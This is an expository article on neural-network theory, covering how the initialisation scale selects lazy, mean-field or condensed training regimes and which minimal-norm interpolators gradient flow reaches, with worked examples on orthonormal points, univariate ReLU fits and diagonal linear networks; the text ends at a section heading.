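# Initialisation scale, the mean-field regime and implicit bias in neural networks

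## Many perfect fits, and what minimal norm means

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm changes little by little until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The weights usually start at random values, whose typical size is called the initialisation scale, α. Modern networks usually have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly. Two settings that give the same outputs on every example can still give different outputs on almost all other inputs. The choice of α affects which of these settings training reaches.

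Theorists have worked out parts of this dependence, mostly for networks with a single hidden layer. The usual candidate for where training ends is the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Training from small initial weights provably reaches this fit in some cases and misses it in others.

### One hidden layer and its many interpolators

The standard model takes an input x with d coordinates and computes

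h(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x), with j running from 1 to m.

Here σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each of the m terms is a neuron with a vector w_j of d input weights and a single output weight a_j. The number of neurons, m, is the width. As a function of x, a neuron is a ramp that is zero on one side of a hyperplane and rises or falls linearly on the other. Appending a constant coordinate 1 to every input allows the hyperplane not to pass through the origin.

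Write θ for all m(d + 1) weights together. Given n training inputs x_i with labels y_i, the squared loss is

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σ_i (h(x_i) − y_i)².

Gradient descent lowers L by taking repeated small steps against its gradient. Theoretical work mostly studies the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, in which dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss and orthogonal inputs*, use this setting but write λ for α.

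An interpolator is a network with L(θ) = 0. Fitting the data imposes n equations on m(d + 1) unknowns, so a wide enough network has many parameter settings that fit exactly. Some of these differ only by swapping neurons, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Others make different predictions on new inputs. For example, a neuron that is zero on every training input can have any output weight without affecting the fit, but that weight changes the predictions wherever the neuron is active.

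Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro found in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) that this freedom did little harm in practice. They trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on images of handwritten digits, with no penalty on the weights. About 32 neurons were enough to reach zero training error, but test error kept falling as they added more. They also randomised five per cent of the labels in a run on 2,000 images and still found no significant overfitting. They argued that most of the perfect fits available to a large network would predict terribly, so the optimiser must be finding an unusual few, perhaps those of small norm. This tendency to reach some interpolators rather than others, with no penalty term in the loss, is called an implicit bias.

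### Why regression remembers its starting point

The mechanism is easiest to see in linear regression, where the model is w·x and the gradient of the squared loss is a linear combination of the training inputs x_i. Training therefore changes w only within the span of those inputs and leaves any component of the starting vector perpendicular to that span unchanged. As a result, gradient flow ends at the interpolator nearest to the starting vector. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) uses this standard result as its simplest case.

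If the only training point is x = (1, 0) with label 1, every weight vector (1, s) fits it. Training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0), the interpolator of least norm, while training from (0, 5) ends at (1, 5). On the new input (0, 1), the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 5.

In regression, the weights converge to a finite point that depends on the initialisation. In classification with the logistic loss, the weights grow without bound on separable data because the loss never reaches zero. For a linear classifier, the direction of the weights converges to the same limit from every initialisation, as Vardi explains.

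Starting at zero gives the least-norm solution in the linear example, but a ReLU network cannot train from there because its gradient is zero when every a_j and w_j is zero. The nearest substitute is a small α. Whether α counts as small depends on the width m. Large weights give the lazy regime, in which neurons barely move, and weights of order 1/√m give the mean-field regime.

### Rescaling and balance

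For any r > 0, σ(rz) = rσ(z), so multiplying a neuron's output weight by r and dividing its input weights by r leaves the network's function unchanged but generally changes the sum of squared weights. For example, the sum is 17 for a neuron with a = 4 and |w| = 1, but 8 for the equivalent neuron with a = 2 and |w| = 2. To apply a theory of least norm, we need to know which version training produces. Under gradient flow, a conservation law determines this.

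For neuron j, collect the current errors on the points where it is active into the vector

D_j = (1/n) Σ (y_i − h(x_i)) x_i, summed over the i with w_j·x_i > 0.

Gradient flow then reads

da_j/dt = w_j·D_j and dw_j/dt = a_j D_j.

Multiplying the first equation by 2a_j and taking the inner product of the second with 2w_j makes both right-hand sides equal to 2a_j (w_j·D_j). So a_j² and |w_j|² change at the same rate, and a_j² − |w_j|² stays constant. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved more generally that in a deep ReLU network, under any differentiable loss, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared norms of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

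A balanced initialisation sets |a_j| = |w_j| at the start, and by the law they stay equal. Boursier and colleagues draw the entries of w_j from a Gaussian of size α, then set a_j to |w_j| or -|w_j| with equal probability. A balanced neuron that starts away from zero never reaches zero in finite time, so its output weight never changes sign. Neurons with positive output weights can therefore only raise the output, and the rest can only lower it. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) also uses a balanced initialisation, but its α is the length of the whole vector w_j, so each entry has size about α/√d.

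Assuming exact balance is mostly a convenience. If a_j and w_j start small and unequal, the mismatch a_j² − |w_j|² is of order α² (for fixed d) and remains so while the neurons that fit the data grow to ordinary size. Gradient descent with finite steps disturbs the mismatch slightly, changing it by η²((w_j·D_j)² − a_j²|D_j|²) in a step of size η. For finite steps, Du and colleagues proved near-balance only for matrix factorisation, a simpler problem, and with step sizes that shrink over time.

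### From the sum of squares to the variation norm

A minimal-norm interpolator is a θ with L(θ) = 0 for which |θ|² = Σ_j (a_j² + |w_j|²) is as small as possible. Neyshabur and colleagues turned this condition on weights into one on functions with the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. For each neuron,

½(a_j² + |w_j|²) ≥ |a_j||w_j|,

because the difference between the two sides is ½(|a_j| − |w_j|)². Equality holds exactly when the neuron is balanced. Summing over neurons gives ½|θ|² ≥ Σ_j |a_j||w_j|, and rescaling can balance any network without altering its function, so the bound is always attainable. Minimising half the squared norm is therefore the same problem as minimising Σ_j |a_j||w_j|.

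Call |a_j||w_j| the mass of neuron j. Rescaling leaves it alone. Writing u_j = w_j/|w_j| for the direction, each neuron is plus or minus its mass times σ(u_j·x), and the whole network is a list of directions with a signed mass on each. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) the total of the masses goes by the name path-norm. Nothing now prevents the list from being infinite. Let μ be a signed measure that spreads mass over the unit sphere, and set

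f(x) = ∫ σ(u·x) dμ(u).

The variation norm ‖f‖ is the least total mass |μ| over measures μ that represent f. Bach (2014) develops the theory of this norm in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*.

A finite network is one particular μ, so the least variation norm among interpolating functions cannot exceed the least total mass among interpolating networks. For the reverse direction, Bach uses Carathéodory's theorem: when only the values at n points matter, some optimal μ sits on at most n directions. A network with m ≥ n neurons can copy it. Hence, at such widths,

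min ½|θ|² over interpolating θ = min ‖f‖ over interpolating f.

The left side is a non-convex problem in the weights, while the right side is the convex problem of minimising total mass subject to n linear constraints. The convex problem can still be hard to solve, because the known algorithms add one neuron at a time and finding the best neuron to add can itself be hard. Bach found no provably polynomial-time method.

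The minimiser need not be unique. Splitting a balanced neuron into two copies, each with its weights divided by √2, keeps both the function and the norm. Even the function can vary when the norm ignores the bias weights, which set the position of each kink. For one-dimensional inputs, minimising that norm essentially minimises the total variation of the slope, and spreading a bend out does not increase that total. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) includes an experiment in which networks of 20 and 100 neurons fitted the same ten points with visibly different curves but the same minimal norm. Including the biases in the norm breaks such ties in one dimension by weighting the change of slope at each kink by √(1 + x²), where x is the kink's position. The minimising function is unique in the version that *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate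 ReLU Networks* (2023) adopts from Boursier and Flammarion, which adds an unpenalised linear term to the network.

### How a fixed kernel differs

Suppose the directions are fixed, with probability distribution τ over the sphere, and only the output weights p(u) can vary, so that f(x) = ∫ p(u) σ(u·x) dτ(u). The smallest possible value of √(∫p² dτ) over all p that represent f is the norm of a kernel method with kernel k(x, x′) = ∫ σ(u·x) σ(u·x′) dτ(u). It differs from the previous norm only in that the output weights enter squared.

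An average of absolute values never exceeds the root mean square, so the variation norm of f is at most its kernel norm, and the gap can be infinite. For f to approximate a single neuron, p must concentrate on a small patch of directions around that neuron. On a patch of probability ε, p must have height 1/ε, which keeps ∫|p| dτ at 1 but raises the root mean square to 1/√ε, and this grows without limit as the patch shrinks. Accordingly, Bach shows that a single unit-length neuron has variation norm at most one and in general no finite kernel norm.

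A kernel method builds its fit from n functions known in advance from the training inputs, one for each input. A fit with minimal variation norm also needs at most n neurons, but their directions depend on the labels too and have to be found.

### Four points

Let x_1, x_2, x_3 and x_4 be orthonormal (each has length one and they are mutually perpendicular), with labels 3, 4, −5 and −12.

One neuron per point is enough to fit the data perfectly. Neuron i points along x_i, outputs zero on the other three inputs, and needs a mass equal to the size of the label of x_i. The total mass is 3 + 4 + 5 + 12 = 24.

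Two neurons can fit the same points with a smaller norm. The vector (3x_1 + 4x_2)/5 has length one, and its inner products with x_1 and x_2 are 3/5 and 4/5. A positive neuron of mass 5 in that direction outputs 3 and 4 on the first two points and zero on the others. A negative neuron of mass 13 along (5x_3 + 12x_4)/13 outputs −5 and −12 on the third and fourth points. Half the squared norm is now 5 + 13 = 18. In balanced weights, the first neuron has a = √5 and w = (3x_1 + 4x_2)/√5.

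Merging the two positive neurons reduces their total mass from 3 + 4 = 7 to √(3² + 4²) = 5. A positive neuron cannot be merged with a negative one, because each neuron's output has only one sign. No network that fits the data perfectly can have a total mass below 18. In any such network, the positive neurons together must output at least 3 on x_1 and at least 4 on x_2, since negative neurons only subtract. Each positive neuron's outputs on those two points form a vector whose length is at most the neuron's mass, because the inputs are orthonormal. The sum of these vectors is at least as long as (3, 4), so by the triangle inequality the positive masses total at least 5. The same argument shows that the negative masses total at least 13, which gives the bound of 18.

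For any number of orthonormal inputs, the minimum is

½|θ|² = √(Σ y_i² over positive labels) + √(Σ y_i² over negative labels),

the form in which Town and colleagues state it. Boursier and colleagues proved it and described every minimiser: all the active positive neurons share one direction, all the active negative ones share another, and only the division of mass among copies is free. With n labels of ±1, half of each sign, the minimum is 2√(n/2) = √(2n), against n for one neuron per point. At n = 200 that is 20 against 200. Whether gradient flow actually arrives at this minimum is a separate matter, with conditions on both α and the width.

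A function that is simple in the everyday sense can have a large norm. The linear function v·x, with v = 3x_1 + 4x_2 − 5x_3 − 12x_4, also fits the four points. But representing it with ReLU neurons requires opposed ramps, σ(v·x) − σ(−v·x), with a total mass of 2|v| = 2√194, or about 27.9. This gives the linear fit the largest norm of the three.

### When a low norm helps prediction

The two-neuron network of norm 18 and the four-neuron network of norm 24 both fit the training set exactly, but they differ elsewhere. On the input x_1 − x_2, the two-neuron network outputs 0 and the four-neuron network outputs 3. If the labels came from four separate ramps, the lower-norm network is wrong on that input.

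Bach's error bounds depend strongly on the target, the function behind the labels. They apply to the best fit under a cap on the variation norm, not to exact interpolators. If the target is a sum of k neurons with bounded weights, the bound on excess error scales as k√d/√n for n samples in d dimensions, so four times the data halves it. If the target is only assumed to be mildly regular, the bound scales as n^(−1/(d+3)), up to a logarithmic factor. In 20 dimensions, halving that rate takes about 2²³ (more than eight million) times as much data.

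The most direct result for exact interpolation is in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (Li, Shi and Zhou, 2026), which considers noiseless samples in a ball and a variant of the norm that penalises neurons less if they are active only near the ball's edge. If the target has finite norm, the mean-square distance between it and any minimal-norm ReLU interpolant is at most a constant times h^(3/4) times that norm, where h is the radius of the largest gap between sample points. The paper also proves a partial converse. The target must have finite norm if the interpolants converge to it fast enough, do not use too many neurons, and keep those neurons distinct enough from one another. The bound is weak in high dimension d, since n points leave gaps of order n^(−1/d) at best.

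Researchers disagree about how far this explains good prediction. Vardi writes that in linear regression, minimising the norm allows standard norm-based bounds to explain it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that such bounds cover a class of low-norm functions and are typically vacuous for interpolating networks. They add that they know of no theorem tying an individual model's low norm to good prediction. The orthonormal case supports their caution. With balanced labels of ±1, the minimum norm is √(2n) whichever points are labelled +1, so it is the same for meaningful labels and random ones. A low norm helps when the target is the kind of function that can be represented with a low norm, but the norm alone cannot show whether it is.

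Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that the way a network is parameterised affects which functions have a small norm. Boursier and colleagues ran an experiment on two one-dimensional points, with label −1 at −0.5 and label 1 at 2, and a constant coordinate for the bias. The minimal-norm fit is straight between the points and has half the slope outside them. Its penalty is about 1.34, compared with 2 for the straight line. Adding a linear term with unpenalised weights to the same network reduces the straight line's penalty to zero and makes it the minimal-norm fit.

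When labels are noisy, an interpolator fits their errors too. In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro studied how much this harms predictions in one-dimensional regression. They found that the overfitting was either tempered, with the test error settling at a bounded level, or catastrophic, depending on how they measured error.

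## How initial weights scale with width

An initial weight of 0.01 is small in a network of 100 neurons but large in a network of a million. Before training, the neurons' random outputs mostly cancel, but the changes from training add up. A wide network can therefore fit its data while each neuron barely changes, unless the initial weights are smaller in wider networks.

### Sums that cancel and sums that add

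Suppose the weights of a balanced network all start at size α, the output weights have random signs, and the inputs, the labels, d and n are of order one. Each neuron outputs about α² in absolute value. Because the signs are random, the sum of m such outputs grows like a random walk, so the initial output is of order √m α². The masses |a_j||w_j| are all positive, so they add without cancelling, and the total mass is of order mα², which equals c².

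To fit the labels, the output has to change by an amount of order one. If training changes each weight by a small fraction r, each neuron's output changes by about rα². Gradient flow moves every active neuron in whichever direction reduces the error, so these changes mostly share a sign and add up to about r·mα². Setting the total to one gives

r ≈ 1/(mα²) = 1/c².

The boundary therefore lies at c of order one, which means α of order 1/√m.

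Well above the boundary, r is tiny and training takes a time of order 1/c². Well below it, small changes are not enough because the total mass has to grow from c² to order one, which multiplies a typical weight by 1/c if the neurons share the growth equally. A balanced neuron grows no faster than exponentially while the errors are steady, so this takes a time of order log(1/c). The neurons whose directions suit the data grow fastest and can come to dominate the fit.

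For a network of 10,000 neurons the orders of magnitude are as follows.

| Scaling | α | c = α√m | Initial output, √m α² | Total mass, mα² | 1/(mα²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-one weights | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Kernel, α = m^(−1/4) | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Mean-field, α = m^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller, α = m^(−3/4) | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |

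In the last column, a value below one is the relative change in each weight, and a value above one is the factor by which the total mass must grow. The value in the first row is too low, because the initial output of 100 is much larger than the labels and training has to cancel it. The corrected relative change is about 100/10,000, or 0.01.

The mass column is enough to show that the trained network in the kernel row is not a minimal-norm solution. Its total mass is about 100 before training and still about 100 afterwards, because each weight changes by only about one per cent. A minimal-norm interpolator of order-one labels has a total mass of order one.

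Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) found the same boundary in a different model. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, they trained a product of two matrices to match 60 known entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank one. The inner dimension k of the product corresponds to the width. As they varied α and k, the behaviour switched at α²k ≈ 1, which is c ≈ 1. Below that value, training found a matrix with nearly the smallest possible sum of singular values, the counterpart of least total mass. Above it, the unknown entries stayed close to their random starting values.

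### Scaling the output instead of the weights

Many papers keep the weights at order one and multiply the network's output by a factor s. Since σ(rz) = rσ(z),

s a_j σ(w_j·x) = (√s a_j) σ(√s w_j·x),

so the factor s is equivalent to weights of size α = √s. A factor of 1/√m gives α = m^(−1/4), the kernel scaling, and a factor of 1/m gives α = m^(−1/2), the mean-field scaling. It is easy to confuse an output factor of 1/√m with weights of size 1/√m, although they lie in different regimes.

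The equivalence holds throughout training. With the factor s in front, gradient flow is da_j/dt = s w_j·D_j and dw_j/dt = s a_j D_j. Multiplying both equations by √s shows that the rescaled weights √s a_j and √s w_j follow the original equations, with time running s times as fast. A network with the factor 1/m therefore needs a step size m times larger to train at the same speed.

More generally, a model is homogeneous of degree q if h(λθ) = λ^q h(θ) for every λ > 0. Multiplying its initial weights by λ then has the same effect as multiplying its output by λ^q. For ReLU networks without biases, the degree is the number of layers of weights, so a network with one hidden layer has degree two. A bias represented by a constant input coordinate preserves homogeneity, but a bias added in a later layer or at the output breaks it.

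### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the large-weight regime its name and a general explanation. Any smooth model h has a linearised version around its starting weights θ₀,

h̄(θ) = h(θ₀) + Dh(θ₀)(θ − θ₀),

where Dh is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights. The two models always train alike at first. Training is lazy if they continue to do so until the end.

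To find out when this happens, compare two relative changes over one small step: the fall in the loss and the change in Dh. If the loss falls by a large fraction before Dh has noticeably changed, the linearised model remains accurate. For the squared loss this holds when

‖h(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(θ₀)‖ / ‖Dh(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1.

In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative with respect to one weight is of order α, so ‖Dh‖² is of order mα². The second derivatives are of order one, because each neuron is a product of a_j and a function of w_j, and different neurons do not interact. The initial error is of order 1 + √m α². The ratio is therefore of order

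1/(mα²) + 1/√m,

which matches the bound that Chizat and colleagues proved for smooth activations. The 1/√m is the cost of cancelling the initial output, as in the first row of the table.

Width is only one way to make this ratio small. If a smooth model of any size starts with zero output, multiplying its output by a large enough factor s makes its training lazy. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move by an amount of order 1/s, and the scaled outputs stay within order 1/s of those of the linearised model. A standard way to make the initial output zero is to create the neurons in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output weights, so that the two outputs in each pair cancel.

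Once the model is effectively linear, the earlier result for linear regression applies, and training ends at the fit nearest to the starting weights. The function it finds is that of a kernel method with the tangent kernel

k(x, x′) = Σ_j [σ(w_j·x) σ(w_j·x′) + a_j² 1_j(x) 1_j(x′) x·x′],

where 1_j(x) is 1 if neuron j is active on x and 0 otherwise. The term without a_j comes from training the output weights and is the fixed kernel of the previous section. The other term comes from training the input weights.

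Lazy training performed poorly in experiments by Chizat and colleagues. They trained networks of 50 neurons on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, with labels from a network of three neurons. Test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. When they widened a network with the output factor 1/√m, test error rose, but with the factor 1/m it stayed near zero. A widened image classifier, VGG-11, reached 89.7 per cent test accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent when they forced it into the lazy regime. But the lazy version fitted only 61.0 per cent of its training set, so the gap partly reflects a failure to fit the data, not just a bias towards worse solutions among those that fit perfectly.

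### The mean-field limit

At α = c/√m, it helps to magnify the weights. Put A_j = √m a_j and W_j = √m w_j. The network becomes an average,

h(x) = (1/m) Σ_j A_j σ(W_j·x),

and gradient flow keeps its form:

dA_j/dt = W_j·D_j and dW_j/dt = A_j D_j.

The width now enters only through the average, and the magnified weights start at size c whatever the width. The vector D_j depends on the current errors and on the direction of W_j, so two neurons at the same position (A, W) have the same velocity. There is no need to track individual neurons. It is enough to follow their distribution ρ, which obeys

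∂ρ/∂t = −div(vρ),

where v is the velocity at each position. This is the equation for the density of a fluid carried along by a current, except that here the fluid determines the current, because the distribution of neurons determines the errors.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved for differentiable neurons that the distribution in a finite network converges to this flow as m grows. At finite width, fluctuations around the limit are of order 1/√m. Among powers of m, only α of order 1/√m gives a limit of this kind. If α shrinks more slowly, the magnified weights start ever further from the origin as m grows and move by a vanishing fraction of their size. If α shrinks faster, the starting distribution collapses onto the origin, where the velocity is zero.

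The main theorem of Chizat and Bach concerns where the flow ends. The loss is a complicated non-convex function of the weights, yet the limit of the flow minimises it over all distributions of neurons under these conditions:

- The loss is a smooth convex function of the network's outputs, as the squared loss is.
- A neuron's output is homogeneous of degree two in its weights and has a well-behaved derivative. A further technical condition excludes pathological functions.
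- The starting distribution lies in a bounded region and separates a small sphere around the origin from a larger one, so that every continuous path between the spheres crosses it. Neurons spread over all directions achieve this, but no finite number of neurons can.
- The flow converges.

Chizat and Bach assume the last condition and could not prove it in interesting cases. ReLU neurons fail the differentiability condition because their derivative jumps. To cover them, the paper fixes the sign of each neuron and replaces every input weight θ_i with θ_i|θ_i|, which leaves the available functions unchanged but alters the path of training. The theorem also does not specify a training time or a sufficient width. In small experiments, modest widths were enough. When the labels came from four ReLU neurons in two dimensions, a network of 5 neurons failed to fit them, while networks of 10 and 100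 succeeded.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem does not determine which interpolator training converges to, because any network with zero training loss is a global minimum. On the four orthonormal points of the previous section, the two-neuron fit of mass 18 and the four-neuron fit of mass 24 are both global minima. The theorem also applies when a penalty on the norm is added to the loss. The limit must then minimise the sum of the two, which favours low-norm functions. Without a penalty, identifying the limit requires analysing the training path. For diagonal linear networks, this analysis identifies the limit exactly at every c. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Town and colleagues still described the implicit bias in regression as largely open in 2026, and *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) notes how hard the mean-field dynamics are to analyse.

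### When the two layers start at different sizes

Standard initialisations are usually not balanced. Let α_a be the size of an output weight and α_w the size of an input weight. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, describe how both depend on the width with two exponents,

γ = lim −log(α_a α_w)/log m and γ′ = lim −log(α_a/α_w)/log m,

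where m goes to infinity and any output factor multiplies α_a α_w. For balanced weights γ′ = 0 and α is of order m^(−γ/2), so the kernel scaling has γ = 1/2 and the mean-field scaling has γ = 1.

They sort networks into three regimes by the largest relative change in the input weights during training. As the width grows, this change tends to zero in the linear regime, tends to infinity in the condensed regime, and stays of order one in the critical regime between them. They prove that a network is in the linear regime if γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, and in the condensed regime if γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1.

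Without an output factor, the linear condition means that either mα_aα_w or mα_w² grows as a power of m. The product mα_aα_w is the capacity of the network near its starting point, as in the balanced case. mα_w² matters when the output weights start much smaller than the input weights, because the output weights can then grow a lot before the input weights have to change. If mα_w² is large, that growth is enough to fit the data. The network's output is linear in the output weights, so training stays effectively linear even though those weights may change by a large factor.

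For balanced weights with γ < 1, Luo and colleagues bound the relative change by a constant times (log m)/(mα²), which is the earlier estimate with an extra factor of log m. Their theorem for the condensed regime assumes that training nearly fits the data.

The usual initialisations fall on different parts of the diagram.

| Initialisation | Size of output weights | Size of input weights | γ | γ′ | Regime |
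|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, He | m^(−1/2) | d^(−1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Linear |
| Xavier | m^(−1/2) | (m + d)^(−1/2) | 1 | 0 | Critical |
| Output factor 1/√m | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | Linear |
| Output factor 1/m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Critical |

These labels describe infinite width and can mislead at ordinary sizes. With 784 inputs, as in small images of digits, and 1,000 neurons, the capacity mα_aα_w is about 2.3 for He's initialisation and 1.5 for Xavier's. With a million neurons, the values are about 71 and 2. The two schemes therefore belong to different regimes in the limit but are hard to tell apart at a width of 1,000. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that networks in regimes between the extremes can generalise better, depending on the task.

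Luo and colleagues illustrated the diagram by fitting four points on a line with 1,000 neurons, using balanced weights. At γ = 1/2, where α is about 0.18 and c about 5.6, the fitted curve was fairly jagged, and a plot of the neurons' directions and masses looked almost the same before and after training. At γ = 1, where c = 1, the curve was smooth and resembled a cubic spline. At γ = 1.75, where α is about 0.0024 and c about 0.075, the curve consisted of straight segments, and the neurons with appreciable mass had gathered in a few directions, which they call condensation. In experiments with up to a million neurons, condensation grew stronger with width inside the condensed regime and stayed about the same on the boundary. The evidence for condensation is experimental, since the theorem proves only that the input weights move far relative to their starting size.

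### Curves through points on a line

With one-dimensional inputs, a ReLU network is a piecewise linear curve with one kink per neuron, so we can see which interpolator each regime tends to produce.

Suppose first that only the output weights move. To bend the curve near a position x, the network can share the bend among all the neurons whose kinks lie nearby. Minimising the sum of squared changes in their output weights amounts to minimising

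∫ f″(x)²/ν(x) dx,

where f is the change in the function and ν(x) measures how densely the initial kinks lie near x, with more weight on neurons whose input weights are large. Williams, Trager and colleagues, in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, derived this cost for the kernel regime. Where ν is constant, as for suitable uniform initialisations, they obtained a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. Gaussian weights put fewer kinks far from zero, so curvature costs more there.

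*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) proves that a network of width m comes within order m^(−1/2) of the curve with the smallest penalty. The theorem requires subtracting a certain linear function from the labels, but gives no method for computing that function. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Descent for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression* (Liang and Montúfar, 2024) removes this adjustment and finds two further penalties, which depend on the curve's slopes and overall height. As a result, an ordinary network gives the natural cubic spline, which continues in straight lines beyond the data, only for special data, so the kernel limit is better described as cubic-like. Adding the same constant to every label can noticeably change the shape of the fit.

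These results concern networks whose output weights start much smaller than their input weights. In a balanced network, the other term of the tangent kernel matters equally. This term depends on the share of neurons active at both x and x′, which falls linearly as x moves away from x′ in either direction, so the kernel has a corner at x = x′. The fit then has corners at the data points, which may be why Luo and colleagues' curve was jagged at γ = 1/2.

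The least-norm fit has a different cost. If the norm leaves out the biases, *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* shows that the least norm needed to represent f is

max(∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|),

and that joining neighbouring points with straight lines always gives a minimiser, provided the slopes beyond the end points are chosen well. Ongie, Soudry and Srebro (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extend the formula to several input dimensions.

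The difference arises because the norm does not square f″. Squaring makes ∫f″² depend on how sharp a bend is. A change of slope Δ spread evenly over an interval of length ℓ adds Δ²/ℓ to ∫f″², which becomes infinite as the bend sharpens into a kink. For the points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), joining them with straight lines gives one kink in the middle, where the slope changes from 1 to −1, so the norm is 2 but ∫f″² is infinite. The natural cubic spline has a norm of 3 and the smallest possible ∫f″², which is 6. At x = 0.5, the straight lines predict 0.5 and the spline predicts about 0.69.

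Training can make neurons that are free to move form such kinks. The force on a neuron depends on which training points it is active on, so the force jumps when the neuron's kink passes a training point. Williams and colleagues showed that at some training points, the forces on both sides push kinks towards the point, so kinks collect there. This tends to happen where the error is large and opposite in sign to the errors at neighbouring points.

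Woodworth and colleagues followed the whole transition in a network of 10,000 neurons. They fixed random starting weights, made the initial output zero, and multiplied all the weights by a common factor. With a large factor, training produced curves resembling cubic splines, whose shape changed when they made one layer's weights larger and the other's smaller. As they reduced the factor, the fits approached straight lines between data points, and the relative size of the two layers' weights stopped mattering.

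This supports the idea that small weights lead to low norm, but joining the data points with straight lines does not always give the least-norm fit when the norm includes the biases, which gradient flow trains like any other weight. The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) are a counterexample. Joining them with straight lines gives the function σ(x − 1) + σ(x − 2), which has a total mass of √2 + √5, or about 3.65. The single neuron 2σ(x − 1.5) also passes through all four points, and its mass is 2√3.25, or about 3.61. At x = 1.5 it predicts 0, whereas the straight-line fit predicts 0.5.

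## The norm selected in diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network computes β·x, as linear regression does, but each coefficient β_i is a product of trained weights. This changes only the path training takes through the linear functions, but it is enough to produce both a kernel regime and a rich regime. Woodworth and colleagues worked out exactly which interpolator gradient flow reaches from each initialisation scale.

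In the plainest version, each input x_i has one hidden unit with input weight u_i and output weight v_i, so β_i = u_i v_i. If |u_i| = |v_i| at the start, they stay equal by the conservation law, and a single weight can stand for both. A square cannot be negative, so the model needs two units per input, with opposite signs:

β_i = w₊,i² − w₋,i².

All 2d weights start at α. The coefficients therefore start at zero, but the weights do not, and training can begin.

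### Solving the gradient flow

Let g_i measure how strongly the current errors correlate with input i:

g_i = (1/n) Σ_k (y_k − β·x_k) x_k,i, with k running over the training points.

Gradient flow on the squared loss is then

dw₊,i/dt = 2g_i w₊,i and dw₋,i/dt = −2g_i w₋,i.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. Writing G_i for the integral of g_i from the start of training up to time t,

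w₊,i = α exp(2G_i) and w₋,i = α exp(−2G_i).

Subtracting the squares gives

β_i = α²(exp(4G_i) − exp(−4G_i)) = 2α² sinh(4G_i).

The vector g is a linear combination of the training inputs at every moment, so G is one too. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let ν_k be 4/n times the accumulated error on point k. Then 4G = Xᵀν, and

β = 2α² sinh(Xᵀν),

where sinh acts on each coordinate separately. In ordinary regression from a zero start, the corresponding formula is β = Xᵀν, which keeps β in the span of the inputs. Here it is arcsinh(β/2α²) that stays in the span.

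### The penalty behind the formula

Calculating ν directly would require the whole history of the errors. Woodworth and colleagues avoid this by looking for a convex function Q that the endpoint minimises among interpolators. A vector β with Xβ = y minimises Q exactly when ∇Q(β) = Xᵀν for some ν, which is the usual Lagrange multiplier condition. The flow already supplies a ν with

(Xᵀν)_i = arcsinh(β_i/2α²),

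so it is enough to choose Q with this expression as its ith partial derivative. Integrating gives

Q_α(β) = α² Σ_i q(β_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

Since arcsinh is increasing, Q_α is strictly convex and has only one minimiser among the interpolators. If gradient flow reaches zero training error, as the theorem assumes, it converges to this minimiser for any α > 0.

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4. In the kernel limit, where α² is much larger than the coefficients, Q_α is therefore close to Σβ_i²/(4α²), and training selects the interpolator with the least ℓ2 norm, √(Σβ_i²).

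For large |z|, q(z) is close to |z| ln|z| − |z| + 2. As α goes to zero,

Q_α(β)/ln(1/α²) ≈ Σ|β_i| + Σ|β_i|(ln|β_i| − 1)/ln(1/α²).

The first term is the ℓ1 norm. The second shrinks only logarithmically as α decreases, so α may have to be exponentially small before the ℓ1 norm dominates. If several interpolators share the smallest ℓ1 norm, the second term favours the one whose coefficients are most evenly spread.

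In this model, the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent β is its ℓ1 norm, Σ|β_i|, which is reached when one weight in each pair is zero. Small initial weights therefore lead to the minimal-norm interpolator here.

### One equation, two unknowns

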